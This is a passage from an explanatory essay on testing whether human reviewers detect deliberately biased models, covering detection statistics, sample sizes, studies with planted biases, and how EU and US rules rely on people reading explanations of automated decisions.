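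How strict a team should be depends on how common biased models are and how much each kind of mistake costs. In simplified form, the best rule is to reject a model when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a biased model as from a clean one, where

$$\beta^*=\frac{\Pr(\text{clean})}{\Pr(\text{biased})}\times\frac{\text{cost of rejecting a clean model}}{\text{cost of approving a biased one}}.$$

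If 20% of models are biased and approving a biased model is ten times as bad as rejecting a clean one, then $\beta^*$ = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. A team as skilled as A should then reject about 93% of biased models and 26% of clean ones, so team A is slightly too lenient.

If every reviewer rejects the biased model, $H$ is 1 and $d'$ becomes infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of reviewers, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5/21, or 97.6%. When each reviewer judges only one model, $d'$ describes the group, so you can't use it to grade individuals.

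### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose a county wants to know whether a new procedure reduces approvals of the biased model from 30% to 10%. It assigns half of its reviewers to the new procedure and half to the old one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two approval rates and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of reviewers needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

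The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 10% and 30%, the result is about 62 people per group. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about ten more per group. With only ten people per group, roughly as in the bail experiment, Fisher's test would detect this difference about 6% of the time. A county that ran an experiment this small and found no significant effect would have learned almost nothing about the procedure.

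Detecting a larger difference takes fewer people. Ten per group are enough to show that rejection rates of 90% and 20% differ, but too few to measure $d'$ precisely. The 95% confidence interval for $d'$ would run from about 0.7 to 3.5, which covers both mediocre and excellent reviewers. With 62 per group, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.7.

Few organisations have 62 people who approve models, let alone the 186 needed for three groups. Several counties could pool their reviewers, or each reviewer could judge several unrelated models over a year. However, verdicts from the same person aren't independent, and people who discover one planted model will be more suspicious of the next.

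### Priming and the missing clean model

Warning reviewers to look for bias can make a review seem better than it is. Suppose they reject 40% of biased models and 10% of clean ones without a warning, and 70% and 31% with one. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.0 in both cases, so the warning has made reviewers stricter but no better at telling the models apart. A test without clean models would show only that detection rose from 40% to 70%.

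The warning that Adebayo and colleagues gave to randomly chosen participants did no better. Among people who saw only the classifier's predictions, it lowered the median recommendation for the normal model but not for the faulty one. These people had no information that could reveal the fault, so the warning gave them a reason to worry without helping them tell which model was faulty.

A clean model can also change the verdict on an explanation method. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports average recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5 for three methods of highlighting images:

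| Highlighting method | Normal model | Model that relies on the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People shown Integrated Gradients explanations seemed undecided about the faulty model, judging by its scores alone. However, they recommended it slightly more than the normal model. The study didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped people choose the better model.

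The bail experiment had no clean model, so nobody can calculate $d'$ for its law students. The students had also voted on features earlier, which may have primed them. A county that wants to know how its officials normally behave should hide the planted model among routine submissions and not ask them about bias beforehand.

### An example with planted biases: Two4Two

Two4Two is a program for creating image datasets with planted biases. The images show two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks, that differ in the position of their limbs. Researchers can also correlate other features, such as colour, with the kind of animal, so that a model learns to use them. Participants have never seen these animals before, so they have no prior knowledge that might distort the results.

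In *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), 30 people examined a grid of images sorted by a model's output and judged which features the model used. 83% recognised that it used the limbs, but only 43% identified a planted colour bias and 47% a planted rotation bias. Between 83% and 90% correctly dismissed features that didn't matter. This level of difficulty suits a test of reviewers, because if everyone catches the planted bias, as nearly all the law students did when they saw the bail model's rules, the test can't show whether a new procedure is an improvement.

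In their larger study, Sixt and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and randomly assigned 240 people to three groups. They excluded anyone who twice failed questions about the instructions, and 192 people remained after further exclusions. One group saw a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output. Another saw counterfactuals, which showed how an image would have to change for the output to change. The third saw "concepts", groups of images with the supposedly relevant regions highlighted.

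People who saw the grid judged 80.8% of features correctly, compared with 84.5% for people who saw counterfactuals, which was not a significant difference. People who saw concepts judged only 32.2% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Two of the features were the animal's colour, which the model used, and the background, to which it had no consistent response.

| What people saw | Said colour mattered | Said background mattered | $d'$ |
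|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of images and outputs | 59% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Counterfactuals | 82% | 21% | 1.7 |
| Concepts | 32% | 81% | −1.4 |

Counterfactuals helped more people notice colour, but they also led more people to suspect the background. By this rough calculation, they made people more willing to call a feature relevant without making them better at picking the right one. If the test had asked only about colour, counterfactuals would have looked clearly better. In their written answers, 12 people took very slight background changes in the counterfactual images as evidence that the background mattered, which may explain why more people suspected it.

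Counting changed outputs may also not be enough to verify a planted bias. In the study, changing the colour altered the model's output in 7.1% of cases and changing the background altered it in 2.6%. The gap was not huge, but changing the colour consistently pushed the output towards one animal, while changing the background pushed it either way at random. Testers of a bail model should likewise check whether changing a defendant's race to Black consistently raises the risk score.

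Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including pilots, and estimated that comparing one explanation with the plain grid would cost about £1,400. They paid online workers £11.45 an hour, so a test with lawyers or doctors would cost considerably more.

### Which changes would help

A change to the review can help only if it addresses the failure that the test has found. Five common proposals divide as follows:

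| Change | Failure it addresses | Closest test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates by group | missing information | people told that a loan model favours men |
| Access to the model | missing information | six law students in the bail follow-up |
| A readable model in place of the black box | missing information | 11 law students who saw the biased model's rules |
| Committing to a view first | unused information | physicians who diagnosed before or after seeing an AI answer |
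| Training and warnings | unused information | the dog-breed classifiers |

#### Outcome rates by group

In the example with two districts, counting the model's outputs by race would reveal the disparity that the district rule hides. The outputs must be the black box's own, not its surrogate's, because a developer can choose a surrogate that makes the gap look smaller. About 300 records per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 20% and 30%, and a court has far more records than it has reviewers.

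Interpreting the rates is harder. A model that uses race and one that uses only district can produce almost the same gap, so a reviewer can't tell from the count which model they are reviewing. If recorded reoffending differs between groups, even an accurate model will flag them at different rates. Langer and colleagues point out that the various definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. A reviewer therefore has to choose a standard before using the figures to judge whether a model is fair.

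People may also fail to act on the rates. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, disclosing the gap between men and women significantly lowered fairness ratings only when people also had explanations or knew which colleges were proxies for gender.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that automatic fairness monitoring would alert users when an output needs a second look, and that experienced users might learn to predict unfair outputs. This hope is reasonable, but the paper supports it only by argument and doesn't test it on users. Regulators already encourage regular checks. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, good practice includes asking developers about their own bias tests and considering monthly reviews.

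#### Access to the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this with the six law students they had kept out of the main bail experiment. These students could use the original MUSE tool to ask how the model's predictions differed by race or gender, and it returned rules organised around those features. Only one of the six (16.7%) said they would trust the model, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading surrogate.

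This is encouraging but very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for one in six runs from about 0.4% to 64%. If people had been randomly assigned to the group of six, the difference between 1 of 6 and 8 of 9 would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01). But Lakkaraju and Bastani don't say they randomly assigned people to this group, so the six may have differed from the rest in some other way.

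The lack of a clean model matters even more here because, when someone asks MUSE how predictions differ by race, it organises its answer by race whether or not the model uses race. Students who reject any rules that mention race might therefore have rejected a model that doesn't use race. The students also saw another surrogate rather than the model's raw outputs. In addition, a company that controlled the tool could block questions about race.

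Changing one feature and resubmitting the record is more direct, and it is also how a reviewer could expose a score that someone has set to zero. How many records this takes depends on how often the feature matters. In Le Merrer and Trédan's credit models, replacing four sensitive features changed the output in 4.25% of cases. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 69 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change:

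$$1-(1-0.0425)^{69}\approx 0.95 .$$

A reviewer who tries five or ten records and sees no change has learned little. A script can run the check on every available record in the time it takes a person to try a few. The check will still miss a model that uses a proxy. The company must also give the reviewer the model it will deploy.

The Two4Two results give some independent support for showing people the model's outputs directly. The grid, which contained only images and the model's outputs, did about as well as counterfactuals and far better than concepts. Still, four in ten people who saw it missed the colour bias.

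#### A readable model in place of the black box

Under Rudin's proposal, the model serves as its own explanation. If the bail model is a short list of rules, reviewers can read those rules directly and don't need a surrogate, which could leave out race. The bail experiment supports this approach, since 10 of the 11 students who saw the biased model's own rules rejected it.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that complex models such as deep neural networks typically perform better, which makes them preferable in many situations. Rudin disputes this for data with meaningful features, such as age and criminal record. She argues that when many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. For example, her three-rule list predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS. A good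 readable model may not exist for every task, but an organisation can check by fitting one and comparing its accuracy with the black box's. If the two are close, there is little reason to use the black box. Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that an explanation can help doctors make better decisions without reproducing how the model reasons. That may well be true for a doctor who can check the explanation against a scan. But such an explanation doesn't help an official who has to decide whether a model uses race, because the official needs to know how the model reaches its outputs.

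A readable model supplies the missing information, but it can still mislead reviewers who don't notice that information or understand what it means. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people struggled to find mistakes in a simple linear model of house prices, even though they could see the weight it gave each feature. Participants in the loan experiment could see that the model used the applicant's university but still missed its bias against women.

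#### Committing to a view first

Some reviews ask people to write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. The best evidence for this practice is a study by Xu and colleagues, in which physicians who got written explanations deferred to the AI model more often if they saw its answer before giving their own.

An official who approves models can't make an independent diagnosis in this way. They could write down grounds for rejection beforehand, but the bail experiment suggests that this wouldn't be enough. The law students had already marked race and gender as features that a model shouldn't use, and 8 of the 9 who saw the misleading surrogate approved the model anyway. They had applied their standard to an explanation that left out the relevant facts.

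A better commitment would specify evidence instead of features. For example, the official could refuse to approve any model until someone has changed the race in every test record and reported how many outputs changed. The official would then be asking for missing information instead of just being prompted to think harder. This idea follows from the results above, but it needs its own test, including a check that officials don't also become stricter with clean models.

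#### Training and warnings

A warning did little to help people judge dog-breed classifiers in a study by Adebayo and colleagues. It lowered the median recommendation for the faulty classifier only among those who saw concept scores, and in that group it lowered the recommendation for the normal classifier by just as much. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so the problem wasn't simply unfamiliarity with the technology. In a study by Sixt and colleagues, everyone watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension questions, but those who then saw concepts still did worse than chance, which suggests that training doesn't help when people can't interpret the explanation.

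The written answers in that study suggest a more specific lesson for reviewers, that a bias is usually a tendency. Many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every image. One reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. Most people who thought this way missed the colour bias, while others reasoned that one kind was just more likely to be blue. In a bail review, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that a model ignores race because it rated one Black defendant "not risky". Teaching this lesson might help reviewers use the evidence they have, though the written answers don't prove it.

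Two-sided explanations may encourage people to look harder, but like training, they can't supply facts that their writer doesn't have.

If a county can make only one change, the automated check of race and outcome rates seems the best choice. It gives reviewers information they couldn't get by paying closer attention, costs little and doesn't depend on the developer's explanation. The county should then repeat the five-step test with a new pair of models, because reviewers may still approve the biased model after seeing the check's results.

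## Rules that rely on a person reading an explanation

Several laws rely on a person to catch a bad model or decision by reading an explanation. Some assign an employee to monitor the system, and others give an explanation to the person affected by the decision. How well either kind works depends on who writes the explanation and whether the reader can check it.

### Shared and opposing interests

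*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the person who provides an explanation and the person who reads it want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. Developers looking for faults in their own model are the clearest cooperative case, and a company that builds a skin cancer system with the doctors who will use it comes close. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial setting. It must explain the refusal to an applicant who may use the explanation against the bank, so it gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest.

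A vendor trying to sell a county its bail model is in an adversarial setting too, if the county official wants to know whether the model is fair. But the official may also want the purchase to go through, perhaps because the jail is overcrowded. Then the vendor and the official both want the sale, and the defendants, whose interests conflict with theirs, never see the explanation.

#### Several true explanations of one refusal

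The case against post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings starts from the fact that one decision usually has many correct explanations. Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of income and one for every €1,000 of savings, adds 15 points for men, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points (an invented example). A woman with an income of €30,000 and savings of €10,000 has 40 points, so the bank refuses her. She would have got the loan if

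- she had earned €10,000 more,
- she had saved €10,000 more, or
- she had been a man.

All three statements are true, and the bank can choose which one to send her.

Feature attribution leaves a similar choice. SHAP compares her score with an average, so the result depends on whose average the bank uses. In a model that simply adds up points, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is the points it gave her, $p_j(x)$, minus the average it gave the reference group $R$:

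$$\phi_j=p_j(x)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}p_j(r).$$

If men and women both average €35,000 in income and €15,000 in savings, and half the applicants are men, her scores are as follows.

| Feature | Compared with other women | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −5 |
| Savings | −5 | −5 |
| Gender | 0 | −7.5 |

Both columns are correct SHAP scores. The bank can reduce gender's score to zero by comparing her only with other women, and could defend this as comparing like with like. Bordt and colleagues give their own toy example, in which changing the reference group moves almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

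Their experiments on real data show how much choice a company has among explanations. They applied four attribution methods to one prediction by an income model. The standard version of SHAP gave age a large share of the influence, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the most to capital gains. On German credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

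A company can also change the explanation by choosing a different model. In a simple test on one typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, the SHAP charts for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same kind of classifier trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy. A doctor who saw only such a chart might not notice that the model had learned nothing.

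These results are mostly charts of individual cases. They don't measure how often the methods disagree, and in some cases two methods gave similar scores. The methods also measure different things, so a disagreement doesn't show that one of them is wrong. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is the problem, because without a uniquely correct explanation nobody can object to the one the company picked. The experiments don't show how often companies exploit this freedom to choose. They also cover only explanations of single decisions, though a developer who fits a surrogate to a whole model has a similar choice.

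#### A reader who can check

An examiner can check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model only by running the model on their own cases. But an examiner who can do that can also test the model for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the company's explanations. Even with the source code and training data, an examiner couldn't determine which explanation is right, although they could run much stronger tests of the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial settings, explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful.

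"Trivial" seems slightly too strong. An examiner can't test everything, and an explanation that mentions the applicant's university at least gives them a reason to compare women's colleges with others. But a company that expects trouble would leave such details out.

Repeated dealings may also keep a company honest, because it would lose trust if someone discovered that its explanation was false. Bordt and colleagues accept that this can happen in long relationships where the reader can test the explanations. A vendor that sells a county one model, and whose explanation nobody tests, has little reason to fear that loss.

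#### The case for keeping explanations

Bordt and colleagues expect explanations to remain useful in cooperative settings, for finding faults and for scientific discovery. If one method attributes a classifier's "wolf" label to the snow behind the animal and another doesn't, a developer can check both explanations and lose only time.

Explanations can also help people contest decisions, even when the company doesn't want them to. If an applicant learns that the bank refused her over an unpaid phone bill, she can produce a receipt showing that she paid it, without having to trust the bank. This works well for mistakes in her data, but her own records can't show that the model treats women differently.

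A written explanation also commits the company to a claim that a court can later compare with the facts. This can help even when the company is dishonest, as a recent Austrian case shows, but only if the company makes a mistake.

### What four rules require

The table applies the two questions to four rules, and adds whether the explanation has to be true to the model or only understandable.

| Rule | Who writes the explanation | Must it be true to the model? | Can the reader check it? |
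|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | mainly the developer | implied at most | no right to test the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation using the system | not stated | no right to test the model |
| EU data protection law | the organisation responsible for the decision | yes | not directly, but a court or regulator can |
| US credit notices | the lender | yes, for the main reasons | not directly, but a regulator can |

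#### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output with the help of the available tools.

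The developer decides what those tools are, and either builds them in or specifies what the customer should set up. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the tools to show what the model actually uses. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "correctly interpret" an output using a misleading explanation, and a court might agree. But an overseer could also meet that requirement by knowing that "risky" means a high predicted chance of flight, whatever produced the prediction. The article seems mainly about understanding, and it doesn't give the overseer a right to run tests.

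Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. Before an organisation acts on a match, two competent people must each confirm it separately, although the law may exempt police and border authorities. Those two people can compare a photograph with a face, whereas a second official who read the same surrogate model for bail decisions would be missing the same information as the first.

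None of this is binding yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. The high-risk duties, including Article 14, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties behind the amendment partly to delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations.

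The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A court that bought a risk score in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years without Article 14 oversight, and a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely.

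Two other parts of the Act may do more against misleading explanations. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases and correct them, a requirement that concerns the model's behaviour rather than explanations of it. The amendment also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them, so it can check the explanations itself. It can fine companies that supply misleading information.

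The AI Office mainly oversees systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and systems in the largest online platforms. National authorities would normally oversee an ordinary credit or court model. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in summer 2026 only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their contact point for this work.

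#### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. It calls for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

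An explanation that invents the main elements of a decision would hardly satisfy Article 86. But the organisation could describe its own decision accurately ("we refused the loan because of a low score") without knowing what the score was based on. It would have to rely on the developer for that information, and Article 86 does not require the developer to provide it. The article also gives the person affected no way to check what the organisation or the developer says.

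It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and the applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's published list.

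#### Data protection law and the €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people contest a decision that a computer makes alone, give their point of view and ask for human intervention. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision even if another company makes the final decision, as long as that company "draws strongly" on the score. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the ruling in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

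In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what the "logic" includes. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent showed her to have very good credit. The judgment records that a Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was untrue, because the actual assessment had classed her as unable to pay.

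An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman should get her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have used the list to check whether the company's account was accurate. The court worried that companies could supply false information if people had no way to check it.

The CJEU ruled that the company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a form she could understand, including which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain how it reached the real one. Under this ruling, the GDPR requires an explanation to be both true and understandable. A bank would break the law if it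 sent the applicant in the invented example a statement about her savings and concealed its use of gender.

She might never find out, though, because the ruling doesn't entitle her to the material she would need to verify the explanation. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance, as an Austrian provision did. A court or regulator can compare the explanation with the real procedure, but only if somebody brings a case.

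The ruling also suggests that a company could satisfy the duty by telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the company could again choose among several true ones. A court might accept even a carefully chosen one if the company also listed the data it used. A proxy would appear on that list under its own name, as a district or a university.

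The customer had an advantage most people lack, because the explanation contradicted the outcome. A surrogate with 98% fidelity would have matched the refusal and given the Vienna court no reason to be suspicious. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out that the Court of Justice only interprets the law, so the Vienna court still had to decide the dispute.

An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc calls the added value of Article 86 questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argues that Article 86 can still be useful. One reason may be that it isn't limited to decisions a computer makes alone. If an official read a system's output and then refused someone a benefit, that person could invoke Article 86, even though the GDPR right might not apply.

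#### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

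On paper, this rule requires faithfulness, and high fidelity wouldn't satisfy it. If a surrogate reproduced 98% of refusals but used income where the model used gender, an explanation based on it would give a reason the lender hadn't scored. The lender also has a strong motive to omit gender, since the same Act forbids it to discriminate by sex or race, and a notice that listed either would admit to breaking the law.

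The commentary lets lenders identify the main reasons for a scoring system's refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. Both methods are sensible, but they can produce different reasons for the same refusal, much as SHAP can when the reference group changes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied the rule to complex algorithms in a 2022 circular. It said a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too opaque to explain. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau added that ticking the closest item on its sample form isn't enough if that item doesn't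 reflect the real reason.

The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should confirm that a circular is still in effect before they rely on it. The accuracy requirement comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. An applicant still can't verify the notice and has to hope that an examiner checks the model behind it.

### Green's critique of human oversight

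*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to be in control.

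Human review sometimes catches problems, so the first point is too sweeping if it means that review never does. Nearly all the law students who were given the bail model's own rules rejected the model, and readers of written explanations corrected more of an AI's mistakes on law school admission questions. But Green's argument requires only that governments rely on human review without finding out whether it works in the case at hand.

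In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though the participants' own prejudices still affected them. The study tested recommendations, so it provides little evidence of how a misleading explanation would have changed the results.

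In interviews, participants reported putting their company's interests ahead of fairness. This failure differs from missing information or overlooked evidence, and a more faithful explanation wouldn't fix it. An overseer who works for the organisation that benefits from the system may have interests aligned with its maker's, while the job applicant or borrower has nobody reading the explanation on their behalf.

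The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also relaxed what organisations must do to prepare such overseers. Previously, they had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they now only have to support the development of that literacy, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A test with a planted bias could supply some of the evidence. But if the public relied on the vendor's explanation, its review would have the same weakness as the official's, so the agency would have to publish results from tests of the model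 itself.
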